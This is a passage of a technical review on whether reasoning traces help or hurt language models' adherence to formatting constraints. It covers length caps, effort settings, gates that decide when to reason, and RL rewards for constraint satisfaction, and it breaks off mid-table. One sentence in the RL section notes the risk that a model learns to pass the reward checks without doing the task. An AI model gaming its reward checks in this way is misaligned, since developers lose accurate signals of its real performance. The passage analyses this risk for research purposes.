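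Soft accuracy gives the hypothesis a little more support. Its standard error is also about 1.8 points, judging from the original model's scores on prompts with one, two and three constraints, so the 5.75-point drop between the 1k and 8k models is just large enough to be significant. These calculations treat the models' scores as independent, but every model answered the same prompts, so the true errors are probably a little smaller. But the table has only one training run per cap, and another run might have come out differently.

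The 1k model's loss in mathematics is much clearer, at 7.40 points on average. Its accuracy fell from 28.33% to 14.27% on AIME 2024 and from 67.73% to 58.20% on the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, while Minerva hardly changed. The 4k and 8k caps improved mathematics scores by almost four points. Only the 1k cap raised hard accuracy, and that gain could be due to chance. Fu and colleagues do not report how often the capped models were right when the prompt had constraints, so the caps' effect on correctness in MathIF itself is unknown.

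The accuracy of a model trained with a token cap also depends on how many tokens it may use later. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with a 4k-token cap. On AIME, the trained model scored 34.8 points higher than the original when both had 4k tokens, but 30.2 points lower when both had 64k. At the larger limit, its outputs averaged about 5,000 tokens, compared with 27,000 for the original. Adding "Wait" to prolong its reasoning did not recover the lost accuracy.

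The zero reward for unfinished attempts appears to be largely responsible. When Zavidnyi and colleagues closed such attempts and let the model give an answer that could earn a reward, the loss at large limits mostly disappeared, but so did most of the gain at small ones. Capped training does less harm where long reasoning brings little benefit. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, training with an 8k cap cut the model's average output from 11,150 tokens to 4,560 and lowered its accuracy by 2.2 points at the 64k limit. These tests measured accuracy and length, with no formatting constraints.

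### The L1 models on MathIF

MathIF's main results include both L1 models, so they can be compared with the models they came from. The right baseline is DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, because Aggarwal and Welleck's set-up shows that they started from it. Their introduction describes L1 as based on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model that other researchers had trained by RL, with outputs of up to 24k tokens, to make DeepScaleR. All figures are percentages.

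| Model | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Correctness, no constraints | Correctness, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.14 | 36.62 | 52.86 | 31.67 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 14.52 | 34.52 | 58.10 | 36.19 |
| L1-Exact | 19.76 | 39.60 | 53.81 | 42.86 |
| L1-Max | 19.76 | 39.40 | 55.48 | 45.71 |

Both L1 models beat both predecessors on adherence and on correctness with constraints. Each satisfied every constraint on 22 more prompts than DeepScaleR, a gain of 5.24 points that is barely significant. L1-Max also solved 40 more constrained problems than DeepScaleR, well beyond sampling error, and L1-Exact solved 28 more. On problems without constraints, they scored 2.62 and 4.29 points lower than DeepScaleR, which could be chance. If correctness and adherence are independent, joint accuracy rises from about 5% for DeepScaleR to 9% for L1-Max. That is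 still low, but the improvement on both measures is evidence against the idea that following instructions must compromise reasoning.

It is less clear that shorter traces caused the improvement. L1's training problems all contained an instruction about the output, and the reward depended on following it, so the models may have learned to attend more to instructions in general. The length reward also counts the whole output, so training may have shortened the final answer as well as the trace, and a shorter answer has fewer places where a stray comma could appear. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* shows that answer length can matter a lot. With thinking on, Qwen3 models did 8.5 points worse on constraints that demand an exact form, but only about two points worse when the comparison was limited to pairs of answers of similar length.

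Running out of tokens could explain part of the gain in correctness. DeepScaleR's score falls by 22 points when the prompt has constraints, while L1-Max's falls by 10. If constraints make DeepScaleR reason for longer, more of its outputs will hit MathIF's token cap before they reach an answer.

Aggarwal and Welleck have already trained a suitable control. For comparison with L1, they trained DeepScaleR with a 4k limit and no requested length. Its mathematics accuracy was about the same as L1-Max's and about 1% higher than L1-Exact's, but it was not among the 23 models tested on MathIF. If it followed instructions as well as L1, short outputs would probably explain L1's better adherence. If it did no better than DeepScaleR, training on length instructions would be the more likely cause.

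Later work on shortening reasoning traces does not always measure instruction adherence. *ExpThink* (2026) trains the same R1-distilled 1.5B model to reason more briefly and tests it on eight benchmarks of mathematics, code, science and general knowledge, none of which tests formatting constraints.

### Whether length causes the loss

The main evidence that long reasoning traces harm adherence comes from sorting outputs by length. Fu and colleagues divided the MathIF outputs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-32B into six groups by trace length in tokens. In all three models, hard and soft accuracy fell as the traces got longer.

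But harder problems produce longer traces, and the models may break more constraints on hard problems for reasons other than trace length. Qwen3-32B satisfied every constraint on 73.33% of GSM8K prompts and 18.33% of AIME prompts. Suppose trace length had no effect, and a group of short traces came 80% from GSM8K and 20% from AIME, while a group of long traces had the opposite mix. Hard accuracy would still be 62% in the short group and 29% in the long one, even though shortening a trace would not improve it.

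Adherence does not fall with problem difficulty in every model, which complicates both explanations. OlympicCoder-32B satisfied every constraint on 36.67% of prompts from GSM8K, a set of primary-school problems, and 38.33% of prompts from AIME, a mathematics competition. If its traces were substantially longer on AIME, the extra length did not visibly reduce adherence.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, found only weak correlations between reasoning length and the change in score from reasoning. Prompt difficulty distorts this measure less, because a hard prompt lowers the score both with and without reasoning. With IFEval's 541 prompts, a correlation beyond about ±0.08 is unlikely to be due to chance, and four of the 13 models exceeded that. The correlation was negative, as expected, for the two R1-distilled models, but positive for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. Length may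 therefore matter in some models, but it explains at most 3% of the variation in score change.

Whether longer reasoning goes with better or worse adherence also seems to depend on the type of constraint. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* reports that, in the Qwen3 models it covers, longer traces went with slightly worse adherence to constraints on counting and overall structure (a correlation of about −0.10) and slightly better adherence to constraints on exact form (+0.18).

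These results do not rule out harm from very long traces. IFEval's writing requests need less reasoning than a competition problem, and most of Li and colleagues' models reasoned only because the prompt told them to. An effect that is small over a few hundred tokens could be large over ten thousand. Difficulty may also matter apart from length. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that models' traces broke more instructions about the trace itself on harder problem sets, even after adjusting for length.

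A better test varies the length while keeping the problem fixed. Fu and colleagues did this by budget forcing with "Wait" alone, increasing the number of insertions from two to eight on the same 90 GSM8K prompts. Soft accuracy fell, and differences in difficulty cannot explain the fall. This is the strongest evidence in the study that length itself does harm, but it comes from one small model, and with 90 prompts the standard error of each score could be as much as five points.

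Inserting "Wait" also changes what the model writes. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) reports that such insertions lengthened the average trace from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens while accuracy steadily declined. The model often abandoned a sound partial solution and tried a different approach. A model that does this might well break a constraint for reasons unrelated to how far its reasoning is from the prompt.

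*Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026), a study of small reasoning models choosing bids in auctions, uses a cleaner design. The researchers forced each model to reason for exactly 0, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 768 tokens and then read out its choice. Because the model always picked its most likely next token, each shorter trace was the opening of the longer ones. On MathIF, one could cut a trace at 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, make the model answer each time, and check whether each answer meets the constraints.

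However, cutting a trace short removes reasoning as well as reducing the distance between the instruction and the answer, so the experiment would need a second part. The researcher would let the model finish reasoning and then insert irrelevant text of various lengths before the answer. If adherence fell as the inserted text grew, distance would be the cause. If it fell only when the model reasoned for longer, the content of the reasoning would be the more likely cause.

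### Adherence at different effort settings

Many newer models have a setting for how much they reason, so one model's reasoning levels can be compared on identical prompts. Xu and colleagues ran GPT-OSS 120B at three effort levels on ComplexIF's 1,245 program-checked tasks. The model satisfied every constraint on 12.7% of tasks at low effort, 16.5% at medium and 23.1% at high. The standard error of each score is about one point, so these differences are not noise. The average response grew from 767 tokens at low effort to 4,088 at high. Switching thinking on made a larger difference, raising Qwen3.5 9B's score by 12.0 points to 28.0% and the 27B version's by 15.3 points to 37.6%.

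This is the opposite of what one would expect from MathIF. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets the model plan its response around the constraints and check them before it answers. ComplexIF tasks usually involve writing something in an awkward form, so the model can use much of the extra reasoning to work on the constraints, whereas on a MathIF problem it presumably uses most of it for the mathematics. What the model reasons about may then matter more than how long it reasons, and a short limit could remove the steps in which it checks its format.

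The models differ as well as the tasks. Fu and colleagues tested models available in May 2025, while GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 came later, and their developers may have trained them to follow instructions with reasoning switched on. ComplexIF's program-checked tasks also aren't scored for correctness. Running GPT-OSS on MathIF at low, medium and high effort would show whether the gain holds when the model has a hard problem to solve, and how many correct answers it loses at lower effort.

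## Choosing when the model should reason

The fixes above leave the model reasoning on every prompt. Because reasoning improves adherence on some prompts and worsens it on others, a developer could add a gate, a step that determines for each prompt whether the model reasons or answers directly. Li and colleagues built two gates, and the better one recovered most of the adherence their models had lost to reasoning. However, most of the models would have done slightly better without reasoning on any prompt than with this gate, and the study included no task on which skipping reasoning would do much harm.

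### Adherence with and without reasoning

Llama-3-8B-Instruct's IFEval score fell 16 points, the largest drop in the study. On ComplexBench, every model did worse with reasoning, with drops ranging from 0.1 points for DeepSeek-V3 to 10 points for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Li and colleagues report the same pattern in their NeurIPS 2025 abstract, where they count more than 20 models.

Reasoning lowered scores much less in models with built-in reasoning than in models that were only prompted to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval with thinking off and 90.2% with it on. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3, but R1 had extra training, so reasoning is not the only difference between them.

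The scores for the small distilled reasoning models are hard to trust. Li and colleagues report 30.9% on IFEval for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B without the added instruction to think. Wu and colleagues report 55.08% for the same model using hard accuracy, which can never exceed the share of constraints satisfied. The scoring program may have treated the reasoning trace as part of the answer, as it did with the Italian haiku.

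To find out when reasoning helps, the researchers read the responses to all 541 IFEval prompts and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench. They found two kinds of benefit, which they illustrate with Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

- **Structure.** A prompt asked for the name of a fashion company and told the model to repeat the request first. The direct answer skipped the repetition, while the answer after reasoning included it.
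- **Exact wording that goes against habit.** A cover letter had to end with a phone number and nothing after it. The direct answer added a full stop, and the answer after reasoning left it out.

They also found two kinds of harm:

- **Attention to content at the expense of a mechanical rule.** A hotel advertisement had to begin by repeating the request and could not contain commas. The direct answer left out the request's last sentence. The answer after reasoning copied that sentence too, and it contains a comma.
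- **Helpful additions that break a rule.** Models added English text to answers that had to be entirely in another language, or commentary to answers that had to be only a quotation.

The hotel example doesn't fit its label very well. The model broke the ban on commas because it repeated the request more completely, as instructed, and the two instructions conflict if the last sentence counts as part of the request.

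### Two gates and a few-shot prompt

In self-selective reasoning, the model first reads the instruction and predicts whether reasoning would help it satisfy the constraints, outputting "YES" or "NO". If it outputs "YES", it reasons before answering; otherwise, it answers directly.

In classifier-selective reasoning, a separate model makes the decision. The researchers build one classifier for each target model:

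1. The target model answers every prompt with and without reasoning.
2. Each prompt gets the label 1 if the answer with reasoning satisfies more constraints, and 0 otherwise. Ties therefore count as 0.
3. The researchers fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half the prompts to predict the label from the instruction alone.
4. On the other half, the target model reasons only when the classifier predicts 1.

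They also tried a few-shot prompt, which keeps the reasoning but adds worked examples that correct past failures, four for IFEval and three for ComplexBench. The table shows the percentage of IFEval constraints that each of five models satisfied. The last column is the share of the loss from reasoning that the classifier recovered. For Llama-3-8B, reasoning lowered the score by 16.2 points and the classifier recovered 10.7, about two thirds.

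| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Few-shot | Self-selective | Classifier | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 59.0 | 69.7 | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 85.6 | 77.3 | 44.5 | 77.3 | 83.2 | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.9 | 79.5 | 80.2 | 80.8 | 85.8 | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 84.8 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.6 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 59.7 | 68.8 | 188% |

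Few-shot examples lowered the IFEval scores of seven of the 13 models listed, and the average score fell by about nine points, though Li and colleagues describe the few-shot gains as modest. The Llama models' losses are so large that something other than weak examples probably caused them. The template places the examples after the user's instruction, so a model may have answered the last example instead of the user.

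The self-selective gate helped little on IFEval. Three Llama models scored exactly the same as with reasoning on every prompt, presumably because they almost always replied "YES". Mixtral-8x7B scored 33.1%, compared with 53.0% without reasoning and 56.4% with it. A gate that chooses between two answers would have to choose the worse one almost every time to score that low, so a fault in the set-up seems more likely.

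Li and colleagues report that the models' own decisions about when to reason had high recall and low precision. Recall is how often the model chooses to reason when reasoning would help, and precision is how often reasoning helps when the model chooses it. If reasoning helps on 5 prompts out of 100, a model that always chooses to reason has 100% recall and 5% precision.

Low precision is less serious than it sounds, because precision counts it as a mistake when the gate chooses to reason on a prompt that scores the same either way. These mistakes waste tokens but break no constraints. Adherence suffers when the gate reasons on prompts where reasoning does harm, and precision does not show how often this happens because it groups those prompts with the ties.

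The classifiers' accuracy is also hard to interpret. It was typically 75% to 92% on validation prompts, but if reasoning helps on one prompt in ten, a classifier that always predicts that it won't help is right 90% of the time. The validation set was a tenth of the training half, or about 27 prompts for IFEval. The researchers used validation accuracy to choose among five base models, four learning rates and up to eight passes over the data, so the highest score may be partly due to luck.

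### The missing comparison

The share of the loss recovered can make a gate look better than it is, because a gate that never reasons recovers 100%. On IFEval, ten of the 13 models scored higher by always answering directly than by using the classifier, and Mixtral scored higher by always reasoning. The other two models did better with the classifier. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a clear gain of 5.2 points over direct answers, while R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gained 0.2. On ComplexBench, the classifier usually scored within a point of direct answers.

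The comparison is not exact, because the researchers tested the classifiers on half the prompts, while the other scores appear to cover all of them. For a single model, a gap of two or three points could come from which half they used. But if the classifiers had identified the prompts where reasoning helps, more than two of the 13 should have beaten both fixed policies.

A developer who needs only IFEval-style answers can therefore switch reasoning off and skip the classifier. A gate is worth building when some prompts need reasoning to be answered correctly, but the study tested no such prompts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they looked only at instruction following, so the gates' effect on accuracy is unknown. They could lower it considerably, because the training label ignores correctness. If reasoning corrected a wrong answer to a competition problem but added a forbidden comma,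 the label would be 0, and the classifier would learn to skip the reasoning. Labelling each prompt by whether the answer is both right and compliant would avoid this.

The classifiers were also trained on one half of IFEval and tested on the other. Both halves contain the same constraint types, so a classifier could learn that the model should answer directly when a prompt bans commas, without learning anything that applies to new types of constraint. IFBench would be a fairer test because it uses different types.

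### What a perfect gate could gain

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (June 2026) gives a cleaner comparison by testing five Qwen3 models on IFEval with thinking on and off, keeping the weights and the user's prompt the same. Thinking lowered hard accuracy by only 0.55 to 3.52 points, but 10% to 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail. Most of these switches cancelled out in the average.

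These switches determine how much a gate can gain. A perfect gate would pass every prompt that the model passes in at least one mode. Its score is therefore the score with thinking off plus the prompts that thinking rescues:

$$\text{perfect gate} = \text{off} + \text{helped} = \text{on} + \text{hurt}$$

The table gives hard accuracy in percent. The helped and hurt columns give the number of prompts out of 541, calculated from the study's percentages.

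| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Helped | Hurt | Perfect gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.48 | 58.96 | 45 | 64 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.01 | 70.61 | 30 | 43 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.05 | 73.75 | 28 | 35 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.52 | 75.97 | 26 | 29 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.16 | 73.94 | 25 | 37 | 80.8 |

A perfect gate would score 4.6 to 8.3 points higher than leaving thinking off, and 5.4 to 11.8 points higher than leaving it on. These gains are larger than the average effect of thinking would suggest, but the four larger models would still fail about a fifth of the prompts, because they fail those in both modes.

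A real gate would gain much less. For Qwen3-32B, thinking helps on 25 of the 541 prompts and hurts on 37. A gate that turned thinking on for 60% of the first group and 20% of the second would gain 15 prompts and lose about seven, a net improvement of roughly 1.4 points over leaving thinking off. A random gate would lose more prompts than it gained for every Qwen3 model.

Some of the switches may be unpredictable even in principle. If a model passed each prompt half the time in either mode, purely by chance, the two runs would differ on half the prompts. A perfect gate would then appear to raise the score from 50% to 75%, although nothing in the prompt reveals which run will succeed. The researcher always took the model's most likely next token, which removes random sampling, but a slight change of wording can still change whether a borderline answer passes. Reruns with other random seeds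 gave nearly the same average effect of thinking. Separating real effects from luck would also require knowing how often a prompt's result switches when its wording changes slightly and the mode stays the same.

The best default also depends on the model family. Thinking raised hard accuracy by 1.5 to 3.3 points in three of Tencent's four Hunyuan models and made no difference in the fourth. Between 19% and 24% of the prompts switched, so a gate could improve accuracy more in this family, but it should leave thinking on in uncertain cases.

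A simple gate might turn thinking on or off according to the type of constraint. With thinking on, the Qwen3 models scored 5.3 points higher on constraints that involve counting or overall structure, such as a word count or a minimum number of highlighted sections. They scored lower on constraints that require an exact form, such as a ban on commas or a set final phrase. The researcher defined these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, which would normally be a reason to doubt the split. But it held in all four Hunyuan models, where thinking raised scores by 10.6 to 20.1 points on counting and structure and lowered them by 5.3 to 9.6 points on exact form.

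This rule contradicts some advice readers might take from Li and colleagues. Their two examples of helpful reasoning involve repeating the prompt and ending on an exact phrase, but thinking consistently made Qwen3 worse at both. The examples come from one Claude model and may not be typical even of that model. A rule based on constraint type also fails when a prompt asks for 400 words without commas, because the two constraints call for different modes and the gate must choose one for the whole response.

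Reading the trace before deciding might not help much. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* used a separate model to score how closely passages in each trace matched the constraint. The score barely correlated with whether the answer complied. The correlation was about 0.02 for counting and structure and −0.05 for exact form.

The model's internal state after it reads the prompt may be more useful. The researcher took constraints that a model satisfied only with thinking on or only with thinking off, and copied activations (the numbers that a layer passes on) from the successful run into the failed one before any reasoning began. Copying from a single component at one layer was enough to repair 52% of 156 failures on exact form and 31% of 59 on counting and structure. Some failures seem to depend on how the model processes the prompt, and a gate could check for signs of such failures.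 However, activations copied from a run with thinking off might work just by making the model behave as if thinking were off.

### Models trained to choose for themselves

Developers have also trained models to choose when to reason, usually to save tokens. *KAT-V1* (Zhan, Deng et al., 2025) describes a 40-billion-parameter model that writes a short judgement of each query and then switches its thinking on or off. A majority vote over several model outputs determined the preferred mode for the training examples, and RL then rewarded both the choice of mode and the final response. The model scored 93.3 on AIME 2024 and 88.1 on AIME 2025.

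Much of this work measures success by accuracy and output length, which would not show whether a model broke a formatting rule. *AdaptThink* (2025) trains models to answer easy mathematics problems directly and to reason on hard ones. *When2Think* (2026) evaluates a similar model on mathematical accuracy and token use.

Lou, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *AdaCoT*, report both adherence and reasoning accuracy. They first fine-tuned a ByteDance model on examples with either a full trace or an empty one. Another model had labelled each query according to whether it seemed to need reasoning. They then used RL with the reward

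$$R = R_{\text{base}} - \alpha_1 P_{\text{miss}} - \alpha_2 P_{\text{over}} - \gamma P_{\text{fmt}}$$

where $R_{\text{base}}$ is the quality of the response. The three penalties are each 1 or 0, and apply when the model skips reasoning that it needs, reasons unnecessarily, or breaks the output format. Raising $\alpha_1$ makes the model reason more often, and raising $\alpha_2$ makes it reason less.

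After RL on mathematics alone, the model stopped choosing when to reason. Almost every problem in that stage benefited from reasoning, so the model began to reason on everything, including everyday questions. Lou and colleagues prevented this by excluding one token from the training loss, the one right after the marker that opens the reasoning trace, where the model either closes the trace or starts to reason.

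They measure adherence with SysBench, which tests whether a model follows a system message, the standing instructions a developer gives it before the conversation starts. (The appendix wrongly describes SysBench as a test of knowledge about computer systems.) The table compares four adaptive models, trained with different penalties, against models trained to never or always reason. The second column shows how often each model chose to reason on SysBench. All figures are percentages.

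| Model | Reasons on SysBench | SysBench | AIME 2025 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reasons | 0 | 48.1 | 21.0 | 88.7 |
| Always reasons | 100 | 62.4 | 70.0 | 97.3 |
| Adaptive 1 | 1.2 | 57.2 | 73.3 | 91.7 |
| Adaptive 2 | 4.0 | 55.5 | 75.7 | 95.9 |
| Adaptive 3 | 38.2 | 60.2 | 74.0 | 95.5 |
| Adaptive 4 | 15.4 | 55.7 | 72.0 | 97.2 |

The adaptive models kept their accuracy on AIME, where they reasoned on every problem, and lost between 0.1 and 5.6 points on MATH. On SysBench, they scored 2.2 to 6.9 points lower than the model that always reasons. The gate lowered adherence on this benchmark instead of restoring it, because reasoning was associated with better adherence and the gate seldom triggered reasoning.

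Reasoning cannot account for the whole gap between 48.1% and 62.4%, though. Adaptive 1 reasoned on only 1.2% of the SysBench prompts but scored 9.1 points more than the model that never reasons. If the score is an average over prompts, reasoning on so few could add little more than a point. The rest must come from training, which evidently improved the answers the model gives without reasoning. Comparing separately trained models therefore exaggerates the trace's contribution. The Qwen3 experiment avoids this problem by keeping the weights fixed.

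In a second test of the same method, the gate also reduced adherence. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) has 1,012 questions whose instructions go against a model's training, such as a request for three sentences with one, two and three typing errors. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 did best with thinking on. It did worse in automatic mode, and on the Chinese questions it scored even lower than with thinking off. An instruction to make typing errors looks easy, so a gate trained to recognise difficult queries will tend to skip the reasoning that would help the model go against its training.

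Even there, reasoning did not help with everything. On the English questions, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B followed requests for deliberately wrong answers 58.4% of the time, compared with 21.9% for the instruction-tuned version, but it followed requests for code without comments less often (79.7% compared with 85.4%). The two versions also differ in training.

### The accuracy cost of skipping reasoning

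The best evidence on how a self-selective gate affects accuracy comes from *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They asked six models to judge the difficulty of each problem and then choose a reasoning mode, much as in Li and colleagues' self-selective gate. Compared with full reasoning on every problem, average accuracy in mathematics, science and code fell from 51.5% to 39.2% in Seed-OSS-36B and from 36.4% to 29.2% in gpt-oss-20B. It rose by 1.5 to 3.9 points in the other four. Because the effect varies between models, a developer has to measure it on the model in question.

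The two Qwen3.5 models that Ning and colleagues tested were more accurate without thinking, possibly because their long traces hit a token limit. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports a more familiar pattern for the older Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics, where it solved 63% of AIME 2024 with thinking on and 24% with it off.

These figures allow a rough estimate of when switching thinking off altogether pays. For Qwen3-8B, doing so adds 1.3 points of hard accuracy on IFEval and costs 39 points on AIME. If a wrong result is as bad as a broken constraint, and a share *p* of a developer's prompts are as hard as AIME while the rest resemble IFEval, the gain and the loss are equal when

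$$1.3\,(1-p) = 39\,p$$

which gives a *p* of about 3%. Above that share, the model should keep thinking on everywhere unless a gate can pick out the hard problems. Recognising a competition problem is much easier than predicting whether reasoning will put a comma in a haiku, so a gate of this kind could work well even if it knew nothing about constraints.

No gate can do much for a prompt that combines a hard problem with a strict format, as MathIF's prompts do. Switching thinking off might not even protect the format. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens on AIME. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* shows one case where the model left the trace empty but wrote "wait" and kept reasoning in the final answer, where every word counts towards a 30-word limit.

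## Rewarding constraint satisfaction during reinforcement learning

A developer can train a model to follow constraints while it reasons, instead of deciding when it should reason. A program that checks a constraint can also supply the reward, so that RL makes compliant answers more likely. In 2025 several groups showed that this improves adherence considerably, including in reasoning models, with small losses in mathematics accuracy where they measured it. A greater risk is that the model learns to pass the checks without doing the task.

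### Why a reward for correct answers is not enough

In the earlier example, four of 16 attempts at a problem are right, and each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If two of the right attempts and six of the wrong ones contain a comma, the eight attempts with commas have an average advantage of zero, and so do the eight without. Training therefore pushes the model neither towards commas nor away from them.

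Real groups are rarely this evenly balanced. If three of the four correct attempts contain commas, the nine attempts with commas average +0.19 and the seven without average −0.25, so training makes commas slightly more likely even though nobody asked for them. Chance imbalances cancel out over many problems, but consistent ones do not. For example, if correct solutions tend to be long, training favours long answers, and the model may get worse at keeping to a word limit.

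Fu and colleagues added 0.1 to the reward when an output used the markers around the reasoning trace. The table shows the effect of this bonus on the four Qwen2.5 models they trained by RL without SFT. Mathematics accuracy is the average over five benchmarks, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Hard accuracy before RL | After RL | After RL with bonus | Mathematics after RL | Mathematics with bonus |
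|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00 | 9.52 | 10.95 | 14.58 | 11.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95 | 10.48 | 14.52 | 28.39 | 24.80 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28 | 8.33 | 7.62 | 24.88 | 23.95 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76 | 7.85 | 7.86 | 32.61 | 32.66 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, the bonus recovered most of the hard accuracy lost to RL, but mathematics accuracy was 3.59 points lower than with plain RL. The recovery was 17 prompts out of 420, which is within sampling error, and the two Math models showed no benefit.

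The bonus does not depend on meeting the user's constraints, so a response full of forbidden commas can earn it as easily as a compliant one. If the bonus does help, it may be because the markers keep the reasoning out of the final answer, where a ban on commas would apply to it. In MathIF's main comparison, the four models that did not use markers generally followed instructions less well than others of similar size.

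The decline in mathematics may come from the way GRPO scales rewards. If all 16 attempts at a hard problem are wrong and four of them use the markers, those four earn 0.1 and the rest earn 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the four get an advantage of +1.73, the same as if they had been correct. On the hardest problems, a bonus intended to be small can therefore become the only training signal.

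### Rewarding the constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues reward the model directly for satisfying constraints. They take ordinary requests from a public training set and append up to six constraints to each, drawn from IFEval's 25 types and 29 new ones, using a list of conflicts to avoid contradictory combinations. Most experiments use 60,000 to 100,000 of these prompts. A program checks whether a response satisfies each constraint, and the reward is a weighted sum of the results.

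They applied this to an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, Ai2's open model. IFEval accuracy rose from 81.1% to 92.2%. On IFBench, whose constraint types do not appear in the training prompts, accuracy rose from 25.5% to 44.6%. Among these unseen types, it rose most for constraints on individual words, from 7.0% to 48.1%.

Generalization has limits even within one type of constraint. When the maximum number of sentences ranged from 20 to 40 in the training prompts and from 1 to 20 in the test prompts, the model scored lower than when the two ranges matched. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the matching range, and often better. Training with more constraints per prompt also helped, even though IFBench prompts have at most two.

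The Tülu model's score on GSM8K, a mathematics test, fell only slightly, from 84.3% to 83.2%. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.7% to 66.4%. The larger drop, from 33.5 to 21.3, was on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to general requests. This was an early sign that the answers themselves had got worse.

Pyatkin and colleagues also trained base models, which have had no instruction tuning, using a template that makes them reason before they answer. After training, the Llama 3.1 base model scored 54.1% on IFBench, almost ten points above the trained Tülu model built on the same base. The researchers conclude that reasoning improves generalization to new constraints. That may be right, but the reasoning models could also write up to 10,240 tokens in training, while the others could write only 2,048. It is unknown whether the training made the reasoning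 models worse at mathematics. The Qwen2.5 model trained this way scored 15.3% on GSM8K, but it started without instruction tuning and there is no score from before training for comparison.

### A curriculum of constraints

*VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses code to check length, format and keywords, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B to judge constraints that code cannot check, such as whether an answer has a friendly tone or suits a six-year-old. This works well, but scoring is slow. It took about 180 seconds per batch with eight GPUs running the judge, roughly 80% of the time for each training step.

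Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, replace the judge with a small classifier. They published the method in August 2025, and it works as follows:

1. **Build the prompts one constraint at a time.** GPT-4o writes five constraints for each of 3,000 seed instructions. The researchers then make a version of the instruction with only the first constraint, a version with the first two, and so on up to five. After filtering, this gives 13,570 prompts.
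2. **Check hard constraints with a program.** There are 23 types, such as JSON output or a minimum number of words in capitals. Each check returns 1 or 0.
3. **Train a classifier for soft constraints.** There are 25 types, covering matters such as tone, audience and style. The training examples come from responses to the prompts in step 1, so nobody has to label them.
4. **Average the scores.** The mean over all the constraints in a prompt is the reward for GRPO.
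5. **Mix in reasoning problems.** The training set also has 4,501 mathematics problems and 1,929 science questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The classifier in step 3 relies on a simple observation. If constraint *c*ₖ is "write for a six-year-old", the response $o_k$ to the prompt that includes it probably satisfies it, and the response $o_{k-1}$ to the prompt without it probably does not. The classifier *f* estimates the probability that a response satisfies a constraint, and training minimizes

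$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big[\log f(o_k, c_k) + \log(1 - f(o_{k-1}, c_k))\big]$$

Some of these labels will be wrong, because a model can ignore a constraint or satisfy one by accident, for example by writing formally when nobody asked it to. But the labels agreed closely with human rankings on 50 groups of responses. The trained classifier was less accurate and put roughly eight in ten pairs of responses in the human order. QwQ-32B did somewhat better than the classifier, but took 35.7 seconds per group compared with the classifier's 0.3.

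The reward for a prompt with *k* constraints is

$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the program's 1 or 0 for a hard constraint and the classifier's probability for a soft one. Suppose a theatre wants a notice about its ticket sales in at most 30 words, without commas, in a friendly tone. The model's notice has 25 words, contains "1,250", and gets a probability of 0.8 for friendliness. Its reward is (1 + 0 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.6. An otherwise identical notice with "1250" earns (1 + 1 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.93. If both appear in the same group of attempts, GRPO favours the notice without the comma, which is the signal that a reward for correct answers lacks.

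Ren and colleagues use GPT-4o to write the constraints, so their description of the method as needing no external supervision is true of the reward but not of the whole method.

### What the training achieved

After this training, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B satisfied every constraint on 71.7% of IFEval prompts, up from 61.7%. Although its average over six tests of reasoning and knowledge stayed at 52.0%, its accuracy fell from 51.2% to 49.9% on AIME 2024 and from 38.7% to 36.0% on AIME 2025, and rose from 69.5% to 71.9% on a test of formal logic.

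Neither AIME drop is clearly more than noise. Each score appears to average 30 attempts at each of 30 problems, which gives the difference between two scores a standard error of up to 2.4 points. However, the other 7B model for which Ren and colleagues tabulate reasoning scores also lost 0.7 and 0.8 points on the two AIME tests after RL, so a small real loss on hard mathematics is plausible. Such a loss might come from the limit on response length in training rather than from the constraints. The researchers cut off responses at 8,192 tokens in training but allowed 32,000 in testing, and a training limit alone can lower AIME accuracy when the model is tested with a larger one.

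They also removed parts of the method one at a time. All figures are percentages for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Collie is a set of writing tasks with constraints unlike those in training.

| Version | IFEval | ComplexBench | Collie |
|---|---|---|---|
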